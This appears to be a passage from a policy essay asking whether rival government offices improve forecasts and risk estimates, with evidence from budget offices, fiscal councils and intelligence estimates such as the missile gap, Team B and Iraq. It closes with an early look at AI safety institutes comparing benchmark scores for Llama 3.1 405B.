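*Optimal Forecasting Groups* examines this trade-off with a model in which forecasters of the same type are equally accurate and tend to share mistakes. The type whose members' errors are least correlated should dominate a large group, but the most accurate type should be the majority in a small one. A government choosing two or three AI offices is forming a small group, so it should probably put competence ahead of variety.

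Averaging can't remove a bias that all the offices share. Suppose a typical error of 10 combines a shared bias of 8 and a random part of 6 (since $8^2+6^2=10^2$). Even if the random parts are unrelated, averaging two offices reduces the error only to 9.1, and averaging a thousand leaves it at 8. Two AI offices would share a bias like this if both left out a tool that real attackers use.

### State revenue forecasts

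American states are well suited to studying these effects because they forecast the same taxes every year under different arrangements. In *State Tax Revenue Forecasting Accuracy*, Boyd and Dadayan (2014) compared the revenue states expected when they adopted their budgets with the revenue they collected. After removing missing and implausible entries, the researchers had 3,347 forecast errors for personal income, sales and corporate income taxes between 1987 and 2013.

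Some states are much harder to forecast than others, especially those that depend on oil or gambling. Boyd and Dadayan therefore applied one simple forecasting rule to every state and used the size of its errors to measure how hard each forecast was. For 1987–2007, they could also compare the states' institutional arrangements. The table gives the median error under each arrangement, not adjusted for difficulty.

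| Forecasting arrangement | States that have it | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus forecast | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Executive forecast | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Expert forecast | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| Separate legislative forecast | 3.7% | 3.4% |

Boyd and Dadayan found no statistically significant link between any of these arrangements and accuracy after allowing for how difficult the forecasts were. But they also call the evidence for combining forecasts "overwhelming". Researchers have found that even simple combinations of business, economic and other forecasts reduce both the average error and the number of extreme errors.

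Both findings can be true, because a consensus forecast isn't necessarily an average. The members negotiate and may settle near the forecast of the most forceful member or on a figure that suits them all. States tended to underestimate revenue when their taxes were hardest to predict, but the simple rule did not, which suggests that forecasters were deliberately cautious. If every member of a group wants to be cautious, their agreed figure will also be too low.

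The gain from combining forecasts may also be too small to detect. State agencies work from the same tax receipts and similar economic forecasts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8 and each agency is typically off by 3.5%, their combined forecast would typically be off by about 3.3%. Boyd and Dadayan found that the error grows by about half a percentage point for every ten weeks between the forecast and the start of the budget year. A consensus process that takes four weeks longer than a single agency would therefore add about 0.2 percentage points of error, which would cancel the gain.

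Sorting the states into groups is also difficult. In Boyd and Dadayan's survey, executive and legislative officials from the same state sometimes disagreed about whether it had a formal forecasting group. Some of the "other states" combine forecasts informally, which would make the table's two columns look more alike.

An earlier study by William Voorhees did find a benefit. He surveyed forecasters in 44 states and ranked their arrangements by how much consensus they required, from a single executive agency to an independent conference. Forecast errors in the 1990s were smaller where more people had to agree. Boyd and Dadayan, who summarise the study, call the evidence for consensus "slim" so far but add that this doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

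In Illinois, the governor's budget office and the legislature's Commission on Government Forecasting and Accountability publish separate official forecasts. In the table, states with a separate legislative forecast had slightly larger errors than the rest, 3.7% against 3.4%, but the difference could be due to chance. These errors are for the forecast each state used for its budget. A state that picks one of two forecasts gets no benefit from averaging, so the table can't show how accurate their average would have been.

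### Michigan's three agencies

Michigan seems to offer a direct test, since its three agencies each make a forecast before they agree on one. *Michigan Sees Advantage from Consensus Revenue Projections*, from Michigan State University's Institute for Public Policy and Social Research, compares the forecasts with actual revenue for fiscal years 2004 to 2015. The agreed May forecast of general fund revenue was too low by 3% on average. The House agency's forecasts were too low by 3.9%, and those of the Senate agency and the administration by more than 7%.

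The agreed January forecast, made when the agencies have less information, was off by an average of 6% in either direction. The Senate agency's forecast was off by 8.4%, the House agency's by 12.3% and the administration's by 13.8%. IPPSR treats these figures as evidence that consensus works.

The figures for the agreed May forecast look too good. If it were close to the average of the three agencies' forecasts, it should have been about 6% too low, the average of their shortfalls. It could have been much more accurate only if the principals regularly leaned towards whichever agency turned out to be right. A more likely explanation is that the comparison mixes different years. The May figures for the House agency cover four fewer forecasts than the others, and several of the Senate agency's January forecasts are missing.

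With only twelve years of data, one bad year can shift the average a lot. In fiscal 2011, general fund revenue came in 17% above the agreed forecast, which accounts for about 1.4 points of the 3% average. An agency whose 2011 forecast was missing would look much more accurate than it was. A fair test would use only the years for which all three forecasts survive. It would also compare the agreed forecast with the simple average of the three, to show whether negotiation improved accuracy.

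### The size of a panel

In *Organizational Structure and the Optimal Design of Policymaking Panels* (2013), political scientists George Krause and James Douglas asked what kind of consensus group forecasts best and found a trade-off between a panel's size and its diversity. Boyd and Dadayan report that the study covered 25 state groups between fiscal 1987 and 2008. It measured diversity by whether members came from different branches of government and different parties, and whether they were partisan appointees.

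Diversity slightly improved accuracy in groups of three or four. In larger groups it made forecasts worse, and the effect increased with group size. Krause and Douglas think that people with very different expertise find it hard to pool what they know, and that in a big group this difficulty outweighs the benefit of the extra information. An AI conference made up of CAISI, the NSA and GAO would be small enough to benefit from diversity.

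Krause and Douglas (2014) suggest helping larger panels by giving members longer terms, so that they learn to trust one another, and by having them rely only on information from the panel's own independent staff. Relying on one staff could make meetings run more smoothly, but members would also share that staff's mistakes. In the formula above, it might make each member more accurate while pushing the correlation towards 1.

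### CBO and the White House

CBO and the White House have made rival forecasts since the mid-1970s. CBO (2023) compared its economic forecasts with the administration's and with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. In the table, "typical error" is the root mean square error, and a positive bias means forecasts were too high on average.

| Forecast errors, percentage points | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
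|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth over two years: typical error | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Economic growth over five years: typical error | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Economic growth over five years: bias | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Three-month interest rate over five years: typical error | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Three-month interest rate over five years: bias | +1.2 | +0.8 | +1.3 |

CBO was more accurate than the administration, measured by root mean square error, on about two-thirds of the forecasts it compared and equally accurate on the rest. The differences are small, but Congress got a second forecast at least as accurate as the president's.

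The Blue Chip column shows that averaging forecasts can do little to reduce error. The Blue Chip average has a typical error of 1.3 points on two-year growth, the same as CBO's. If 50 forecasters each had an error of that size, and their errors were unrelated, their average would be off by only about 0.2 points. Even if the typical private forecaster were as inaccurate as the administration, with an error of 1.5 points, the errors would need a correlation of about 0.75 for the average to be off by 1.3. CBO notes that its own large overestimates typically came at the same times as other forecasters' because they all missed the same recessions, oil price changes and shifts in productivity.

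Interest rate forecasts are an example of shared bias. All three sets of forecasts were too high for decades because forecasters kept expecting rates to stop falling. An average of the three would have been about 1.1 percentage points too high, a larger error than that of the administration's forecast alone.

A rival could also help by making the original office work harder. Krause and Douglas (2006), in *Does agency competition improve the quality of policy analysis?*, tested this with OMB's and CBO's budget projections. They found that CBO's arrival did not improve OMB's projections, which often became worse. They also found that the two agencies shared public and private information and produced work of similar quality.

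This is strong evidence against the idea that competition alone would raise standards, but it doesn't show that CBO made OMB worse. Oil shocks and high inflation also made budgets harder to predict in the 1970s, and no one can observe how OMB would have done without a rival. The effects of sharing information are easier to interpret. Sharing can help a weaker office catch up, but it also makes the offices' errors more alike, so there is less to gain from comparing their estimates.

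CBO (2025) has since added the Survey of Professional Forecasters, another set of private forecasts, to its comparison. In 2025 the administration's forecast of GDP for later years was well above both CBO's forecast and the survey's median, according to Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts*. It will take several years to learn which forecast was right, but Congress can already use the private forecasts to see which of the two official figures is unusual.

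### Independence and optimism

One independent office might improve accuracy more than two offices that answer to the same minister. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries, 26 of them European, with what happened. Governments were too optimistic on average, and more so the further ahead they looked.

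| Average optimism in official forecasts | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, % of GDP | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Growth rate, percentage points | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Forecast errors normally grow with the horizon, but unbiased forecasts should be too low about as often as they are too high. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. The bias was also worse in booms. When output was 1% above trend, forecasts of the budget balance two years ahead were too optimistic by about another 0.25% of GDP.

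Euro-area governments, whose treaty limits their deficits to 3% of GDP, were even more prone to this optimism. When their output was 1% above trend, their budget forecasts were more optimistic by about half a percent of GDP. Frankel concludes that governments often met their targets by adjusting their forecasts when they should have adjusted their policies. A similar problem could arise in AI if a law restricted every model above a certain score and the office that produced the scores answered to a minister who disliked the restrictions.

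Frankel singles out Chile as an exception. From 2000, the Chilean government had to set its budget using estimates from panels of outside experts, who judged how far the economy was from its trend and what the long-run price of copper would be. Chile's official growth forecasts a year ahead were too low by 0.8 percentage points on average, and its budget balance forecasts were too low by 1.4% of GDP.

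These averages are weaker evidence for the panels than they appear. They cover 1977 to 2009, so most of the years came before the reform, and Chile's officials may have been cautious for other reasons. A forecast that is regularly too low is also inaccurate, although it does less harm than one that is too high to a government that tends to overspend.

Independence doesn't prevent honest mistakes either. In January 2001, CBO projected a ten-year budget surplus of $5.6 trillion. The White House forecast nearly $5 trillion that year, which helped it persuade Congress to cut taxes. According to Frankel, the ten-year outlook soon swung to a deficit of about the same size. The tax cuts caused part of the swing, and CBO had excluded them because it assumed unchanged law. But both offices had also overestimated future revenue, so CBO's independent estimate gave Congress little warning.

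### Fiscal councils

Many countries have created independent fiscal councils, public bodies that check the government's budget forecasts or make their own. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Council Dataset*, counted 54 at the end of 2024. The OBR and CBO are on the IMF's lists, but most councils are much smaller, and some only comment on the government's figures. A council can improve the government's forecast without any averaging of estimates, if ministers are more careful because they expect a public correction.

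In *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2018), Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues compared forecast errors in 27 EU countries in years with and without an independent fiscal council, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected them all in the same year. With a council, governments' errors in forecasting the budget balance before interest payments were smaller by about 1% of GDP, or roughly two-thirds of the average error. But most versions of this result were significant only at the 10% level, and councils had no clear effect on the accuracy of growth forecasts.

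European governments set up most of their councils after the 2008 financial crisis, and the countries that the crisis hit hardest might have made smaller forecast errors afterwards even without a council. Adjusting for Europe-wide events does not fully solve this problem, because the crisis affected countries so differently.

A newer study, *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026), covers more countries and reports a broader benefit. It analyzed forecasts from 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019, using differences in when countries introduced councils to estimate their effect. It found that councils reduced governments' errors in forecasting growth within two years, and in forecasting revenue and spending after four to five years. Metz and colleagues think that governments respond gradually as repeated scrutiny affects their reputations.

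The two studies disagree about growth forecasts, but both suggest that budget forecasts improved. That seems to conflict with Krause and Douglas's finding that CBO did not make OMB's forecasts more accurate. One possible reason is that many of the newer European councils can make a government explain publicly why it rejects their view, whereas a president can publish OMB's figures without responding to CBO's.

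Beetsma and colleagues suggest why councils might matter more for budget forecasts than for growth forecasts. Banks and international organisations already publish growth forecasts, so a finance ministry that strays far from them looks foolish. Far fewer outsiders can forecast the budget in detail, and the ministry knows things about its own spending that they don't. Without a council, the ministry has a near-monopoly on detailed budget forecasts.

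If the same is true of AI, a second official office would add little for products on sale, which METR, Epoch AI and many others can already test. It would add much more for unreleased models and classified hacking tests, where the first office has hardly any rivals, but a second office would also find it hardest to get access to these. And if reputations take four or five years to affect forecasts, developers will release and replace several generations of models before the first office improves.

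### Where the comparison with budgets breaks down

Budget offices can measure their accuracy because they forecast the same things every year and soon learn the actual figures. CBO (2026) reported that its June 2024 projection of revenue for fiscal 2025, adjusted for laws Congress had passed in the meantime, was 6% too low, about the same as its average error for 1983 to 2024.

Even this comparison takes some judgement. CBO's January 2025 projection was $203 billion too low, and about half of the gap came from tariffs the administration raised after CBO finished. CBO doesn't try to predict such decisions. Leaving out customs duties reduces the error from 4% to 2%. CBO can make that correction because it knows exactly how much money the tariffs brought in.

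Two AI offices could also check their capability forecasts against events, but they would need many forecasts to learn how correlated their errors were. With ten pairs of errors and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.86, so the government would not know whether the second office improved accuracy a lot or hardly at all. Past errors might also be a poor guide to future ones, because the models and the tests change quickly.

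Another difference between capability scores and revenue forecasts favours having a second office. A revenue forecast can be too high or too low, but when a sound test of a model errs, the score is usually too low. Suppose two offices' scores each fall 0 to 20 points short of the model's real ability, with every shortfall equally likely and the two shortfalls independent. Each office's score is then 10 points too low on average, and so is the average of the two. The higher score is only 6.7 points too low on average, provided it comes from a sound test.

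The comparison with budgets is much weaker for risk estimates. Suppose one office puts the chance of a major AI-assisted attack at 2% a year and another puts it at 5%. The probability of ten years without an attack is $0.98^{10}$, or 82%, if the first office is right, and $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, if the second is. Ten such years would favour the lower estimate by only 1.4 to 1. It would take about 96 years without an attack to favour it by 20 to 1, even if the real risk stayed the same. Larger disagreements are easier to settle. Ten years without an attack would favour the 2% estimate over a 20% estimate by more than 7 to 1.

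Governments also act on warnings, and no one can subtract the effect as CBO subtracts tariffs.

Offices could at least forecast more common events that bear on the same risk, such as how many AI-assisted intrusions hospitals will report in the next quarter. Comparing those forecasts with the reports would show within a few years which office understood attackers and defenders better. The reports would be incomplete, though. An office good at predicting small, frequent intrusions might also still be badly wrong about a rare attack that shuts down a hospital.

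## Whether rival intelligence estimates worked

Intelligence agencies face much the same difficulty as an AI office judging the risk of a rare attack. They study things that other governments hide, and they may not learn the true answer for decades. But American agencies have made rival estimates of the same weapons since the 1950s, and historians can now check some of those estimates against Soviet records.

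US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a written judgement on a question such as how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would have in five years.

### How the agencies write an NIE

A national intelligence officer runs each estimate and sets out the questions. Analysts from one or more agencies write a draft, and representatives of all the agencies concerned go through it together, often line by line. The agency heads then approve the result. An agency that still disagrees can print its own view alongside the main text. The officers belong to the National Intelligence Council, whose acting chair the Trump administration dismissed in 2025.

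Before 1973 a single body, the Office of National Estimates, drafted US national intelligence estimates. Its members were intelligence professionals, retired officers, diplomats and academics. They pushed for an agreed text and put whatever they could not reconcile in footnotes, according to Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE*. William Colby, then the CIA's director, replaced the office with individual officers, partly because the Nixon administration wanted to see more of the disagreement. But the new officers had no board of colleagues to review their drafts, as Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on some of the estimates, points out in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

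An agency's right to dissent can keep a judgement in an intelligence estimate after someone has cut it from the main text. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected to a draft National Intelligence Estimate's judgement that the Soviet Union would not find it feasible to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. CIA director Richard Helms removed the paragraph containing it, but the State Department's intelligence bureau printed the paragraph as a dissent.

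### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs in place by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. Garthoff reports that the real number in 1961 was four.

By 1960 the agencies disagreed. Their projections for 1961 in the table come from a CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and those for 1963 come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The last column comes from the June 1961 NIE, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The bottom row's entry for 1963 comes from a later NIE, published by the State Department, which covers October 1963.

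| Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Mid-1961, projected in 1960 | Mid-1963, projected in 1960 | Mid-1961, estimated in June 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 | at least 120 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 | 50–100 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 | "a few" |
| Later evidence | 4 | 105–120 | 4 |

The agencies had mostly the same evidence, and very little of it. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union. Howard Stoertz, one of the estimators, recalled in *Interview with Howard Stoertz* (War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, 1986) that measuring the missile programme meant searching a huge territory, which the U-2 could not do.

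When the Soviets paused missile tests for a long period in 1958–59, US intelligence agencies disagreed about why. Air Force analysts concluded that the missile worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the Soviets had run into technical problems, and they were right.

The intelligence agencies also disagreed about how to interpret a failure to find Soviet missile sites. In early 1960 a working group from the three services, the CIA and the National Security Agency looked for launch sites and concluded that only the Soviet test range was in operation, according to a declassified Department of Defense history. The National Intelligence Estimate then in force projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the Army's intelligence chief complained that his colleagues were rejecting negative evidence as insufficient,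 and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

Satellite photographs ended most of the argument in 1961. On September 6, Cabell told President Kennedy that the CIA's figure of 50–100 was "probably too high" (*Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, 1961). Later that month, the agencies cut the figure to 10–25 (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). They now believed the Soviets had built only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and were waiting for a better model. The Air Force still dissented, with an estimate of about 50.

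Four years of rivalry had therefore done little for the main estimate. Averaging the rival estimates would not have helped either. The three 1960 projections for mid-1963 average 433, about four times the later figure, and even the Army and Navy were too high by more than half. Careful readers could see from the dissents that nobody knew the answer, but they had no good way to judge which dissent to believe, especially since each service's figure suited its budget. A large Soviet missile force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles, most of which belonged to the Air Force.

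An agency's accuracy on one estimate was not a reliable guide to its accuracy on the next. From 1963 to 1968, the National Intelligence Estimates projected too few Soviet ICBMs. The Air Force, which had been wrong about the missile gap, dissented in 1966 and correctly said that the Soviets wanted at least as many missiles as the United States.

Rivalry worked much better in the same period when the question was the size of the Soviet armed forces. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that they had 3,624,000 members. The latest American estimate was 4,325,000. Some CIA analysts suspected that Khrushchev was telling the truth, and the agency's director, Allen Dulles, ordered a new study. The CIA pressed each American military service to justify its count in detail, and they often could not. By May all of them had accepted that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct".

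The CIA had similar success with Soviet heavy bombers. Between 1955 and 1957 the agencies projected a force of 700–800. CIA analysts then used U-2 photographs to study the factories and lowered the estimate. The Soviets never fielded more than about 150, plus 50 tankers. In both cases the CIA could break a large estimate into parts and check them, but for the ICBMs there was hardly anything to check until the satellites flew.

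### Team B

By the mid-1970s some influential Americans thought the NIEs understated the Soviet threat. They had reason to complain, because the NIEs of the 1960s had projected too few Soviet missiles. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, took up their complaint. In August 1975 its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, proposed to President Ford that outsiders write a rival estimate. Colby, speaking for the heads of the intelligence agencies, asked the board to examine an NIE already under way before deciding. The board did so, found weaknesses, and repeated the proposal in April 1976.

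By then George Bush, the future president, ran the CIA, and he agreed. The State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis* records that a CIA official, George Carver, drafted the board's letter to Bush setting out the ground rules. Bush wrote "Let her fly!!" on Carver's note. Pulcini connects the decision to Ford's trouble with hard-line Republicans, who disliked détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow.

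"Team B" consisted of three panels, though people usually speak of it as one group. One panel studied Soviet air defences, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third Soviet objectives. All had access to the official estimators' data. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the objectives panel. Its members and advisers included several well-known critics of détente, such as the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze.

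In the *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), Pipes's panel made a serious case that the NIE drafters were "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place. Because Americans mostly regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, the panel argued, the drafters assumed that Soviet leaders wanted missiles mainly to deter an attack. The panel thought the drafters relied too much on photographs and other technical data and too little on what Soviet officers wrote about war. It concluded that the Soviets were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

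Two years later, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). It approved of having outsiders examine the estimates and found that the two technical panels had made a constructive contribution, with real give-and-take between the sides. But it criticized the panel on Soviet objectives, whose members came from only one part of the range of opinion, so that "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". That panel had also spent much of its effort attacking old NIEs, when its job was to write an alternative to the new one.

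The committee also criticised the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to debate famous, articulate opponents and for supervising the objectives panel loosely. Somebody then leaked a garbled, one-sided version of the results to the press. The committee rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate.

Gary Hart, a Democrat, was one of three senators who added their own views. He called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the NIE bleaker. He argued that the agencies could already dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department. He thought a panel of prominent outsiders with a known position had stifled more balanced views.

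Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, thought the one-sidedness was reasonable. The board wanted to know why past estimates had misled the government, so it picked people who had disagreed with them. Someone investigating the missile gap in 1962 would likewise have picked people who had doubted it. Moynihan added that anyone who disliked a panel's findings would call it biased.

The Republican Malcolm Wallop objected to the committee's whole approach because it had made "no attempt to judge which group's estimates" were correct. He argued that an estimate is good if it is accurate, so nobody can assess its quality while ignoring the facts. He wanted separate teams, each making the best case it could, and no new mechanisms for reaching consensus.

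### Checking Team B's claims

Wallop's standard is the right one, but his side has done poorly by it. After the government had declassified most of the records, Garthoff checked the objectives panel's specific claims and found nearly all of them wrong.

- The panel expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The Soviets had 235.
- It expected a mobile defence against ballistic missiles. The Soviets never fielded one.
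- It criticised the NIE for predicting that a mobile ICBM, the SS-16, would remain a small programme. The Soviets deployed none.
- It saw no sign that a weak civilian economy would hold back the Soviet military. Soviet leaders had in fact just slowed the growth of military spending, and kept it slow for nine years.

The panel also found it ominous that American intelligence had no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines. In doing so, it repeated the Air Force's 1960 mistake of treating a lack of evidence as a sign of a threat.

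Missile accuracy is the most interesting case because it was studied by one of the panels that the Senate committee praised. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. In 1974 the agencies put the CEP of the newest Soviet missiles at about 470 metres. Team B argued that the missiles were more accurate, and the NIEs after 1976 generally used about 400 metres.

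In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used Soviet archives to show that the missiles' true CEP was 650–700 metres. The official estimate had already overstated their accuracy, and the revised estimate overstated it further. American analysts also overstated the accuracy of the improved versions that the Soviets began testing in 1977, estimating a CEP of 220–280 metres, while Soviet planners estimated 350–400.

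A few hundred metres mattered a great deal, since the missiles' likely targets were American missiles in hardened underground silos. If a warhead must land within a distance $R$ to destroy a silo, its chance of doing so is

$$P = 1-0.5^{(R/\text{CEP})^2}.$$

Suppose $R$ is 300 metres and the attacker sends two warheads at each silo, with independent errors. With a CEP of 250 metres, the attack would destroy 86% of the silos, compared with 54% at 400 metres and 22% at 700 metres. The 1981 NIE gave the Soviets a 75–80% chance of destroying an American silo with two warheads. Podvig calculates that they barely reached that capability in 1991. By then, fear of a "window of vulnerability" had helped to justify new American missiles.

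Team B may not have caused the error, since Garthoff attributes the change in the NIEs to Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978, which seemed to go better than expected. Even so, the Senate committee praised the technical panels for a good discussion that evidently did not make the estimate more accurate on this question. The committee could not have known in 1978 whether the discussion had improved the estimate's accuracy.

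Soviet intentions are harder to check. Pipes, in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986), pointed out that American officials had moved away from mutual assured destruction, and presented Team B as part of the explanation. That is evidence of Team B's influence, but it could have been influential and still wrong. The political scientist Richard Betts has argued that the two sides were partly talking about different things. Hardly anybody disputed that Soviet plans for fighting a war were offensive, but there was much more evidence that Soviet leaders hoped to avoid such a war than that they wanted or expected one.

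The 1976 NIE already included the view that looks best today. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in the opposite direction from Team B, writing that Soviet leaders did not regard a war-winning position as a practical objective. Garthoff has found no evidence that they ever did. The bureau stated this view through the ordinary footnote procedure, without any outside panel, but few people outside the agencies heard about it because only Team B's side leaked.

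### Iraq in 2002

Dissenters were right again in October 2002, and again had little effect. Senators had asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons as Congress prepared to vote on war, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that it was.

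Much of the dispute concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were more likely to be casings for artillery rockets. It still agreed, because of other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had wanted the tubes for rockets.

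The dissents were in the document, and the State Department's main objection even appeared in the opening summary. But the main text described what "most agencies" believed, which encouraged readers to count agencies instead of asking, as they should have, which ones knew about centrifuges. The State Department's doubts about a report that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa were easier to miss because they appeared in a passage about the tubes, many pages after the document described that report. The public version mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes but did not name their agencies.

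The *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary of the ninety-page estimate. A White House official said in 2003 that the president and his national security adviser had not read all of it.

Deferring to specialists would not always have worked, because the Army's own experts on ground weapons had wrongly advised that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets. Every agency believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so there was no dissent to consider on that question. Inspectors found no stockpiles. The agencies had relied on much of the same evidence, including claims about mobile germ laboratories that an Iraqi defector in Germany had invented. Some analysts had also treated the lack of physical evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding its weapons.

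### Israel after 1973

Israel went further than the United States and built rivalry into its permanent institutions after Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise in October 1973. Israeli military intelligence, which had a near-monopoly on national estimates, had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel. Its analysts explained away a lot of evidence because it contradicted this belief.

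An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended ending the monopoly. The government strengthened research at the Foreign Ministry and in the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. Military intelligence also set up a small review office whose staff argue against the prevailing view. Israelis call it *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". The office can send its papers straight to senior commanders.

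All of this existed on October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. In summaries of its investigations published in early 2025, Israel's military acknowledged that its intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas did not want a major war and that Israel had deterred it. They had obtained a Hamas plan for a large invasion but thought the group could not carry it out. The Shin Bet, the domestic security service, ran its own sources in Gaza, but its published inquiry found that it too had failed to treat the plan as a real threat.

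One disaster does not prove that the reforms were useless, because nobody can count the surprises they may have prevented. Israel also had fewer independent assessments of Gaza than its number of agencies suggested. The Mossad and the Foreign Ministry mostly worked on other countries, which left the main judgement to two services that held the same belief. A devil's advocate could challenge that belief, but commanders were free to treat the challenge as a routine exercise.

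### The limits of reform

Betts had predicted this kind of disappointment in 1978, in *Analysis, War, and Decision*. He argued that in the best-known intelligence failures, some of the right information had usually reached the government, and the leaders who used it had made the worst mistakes. Reorganising the analysts could therefore bring only limited improvement, and each remedy had a side effect. If several agencies argue their cases well, a leader may become more confused or choose the most convenient case. An official devil's advocate has to object to everything, so colleagues learn to discount the objections. Kevin Stack criticised Team B's method more bluntly in a 1997 article, *A Negative View of Competitive Analysis*.

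Betts's argument fits Iraq and Israel better than the Soviet manpower estimate, where a rival analysis changed the official figure within months. He is mostly concerned with warnings of attack, which are ambiguous and urgent, and which leaders often have strong reasons to disbelieve. Competition seems to do more good when an office has time to recount something.

In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers suggested a different remedy, in which agencies make numerical forecasts, score them for accuracy, and find out which methods and people do best. They observed that critics punish the agencies for missing a threat, as before the attacks of September 2001, and then for exaggerating one, as in Iraq, so the agencies swing from one error towards the other without necessarily getting better.

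A common way to score is to take the probability $p$ that a forecaster gave to an event, and compare it with the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{score}=(p-o)^2$$

A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose two agencies had forecast in 1960 whether the Soviets would have more than 100 ICBMs a year later. The Soviets had fewer, so an agency that said 80% would have scored 0.64, and one that said 20% would have scored 0.04. One question proves little, but scores on a hundred questions would give a president a much better idea of which agency's dissents to read closely.

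Most of the rival estimates in these cases were too vague to score. Team B wrote that the Soviets "may well expect to achieve a degree of military superiority", which no later event could have disproved. Team B's forecast of 500 Backfires was wrong, but it was much more useful because people could eventually check it.

### When rivalry helped

Competition did the most good when the question was technical and there was evidence that could settle it. The missile-accuracy panel had a technical question but lacked that evidence. For AI, this favours rival estimates of whether a model can break into a hardened network, since the offices can rerun the test. Rival estimates of what a foreign government intends to do with the model would be much harder to settle.

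The rivals also needed to see the same evidence and have time to understand it. The CIA was able to challenge the manpower figures because it could examine the services' detailed claims. Team B had the data too, but only once, and critics inside the agencies thought its members lacked the perspective of people who had followed Soviet forces for years. But sharing evidence exposes everyone to the same bad source, as happened with the defector, so at least one rival should have the job of checking where the evidence came from.

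A panel's membership matters most when the evidence is incomplete and members must rely on judgement. Moynihan had a point that a panel of known sceptics can be useful, but a government that appoints one should include sceptics from both sides. Garthoff suggests that the United States needed a more imaginative "Team C" in 1976. An AI risk panel made up only of people who expect catastrophe, or only of people who think the danger is hype, would be as predictable as Pipes's panel. Members of a mixed panel could start by writing down which results over the next year would change their minds.

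## How far independent assessments of AI agree

Government institutes have been testing some of the same AI models since 2024 and have discussed why their scores differed. A second estimate helps most when it differs from the first for a reason that someone can find and fix. If two forecasters disagree because they hold different beliefs about the future, more testing may not resolve the disagreement.

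### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. They used easy public tests to learn about their own methods, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

One test, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the model scored 96.4% in the American team's test and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's.

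The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, which means the model failed about 4% of the problems rather than the 10% implied by the first result.

The institutes also used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The score measures how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.

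| Institute | Worked examples | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
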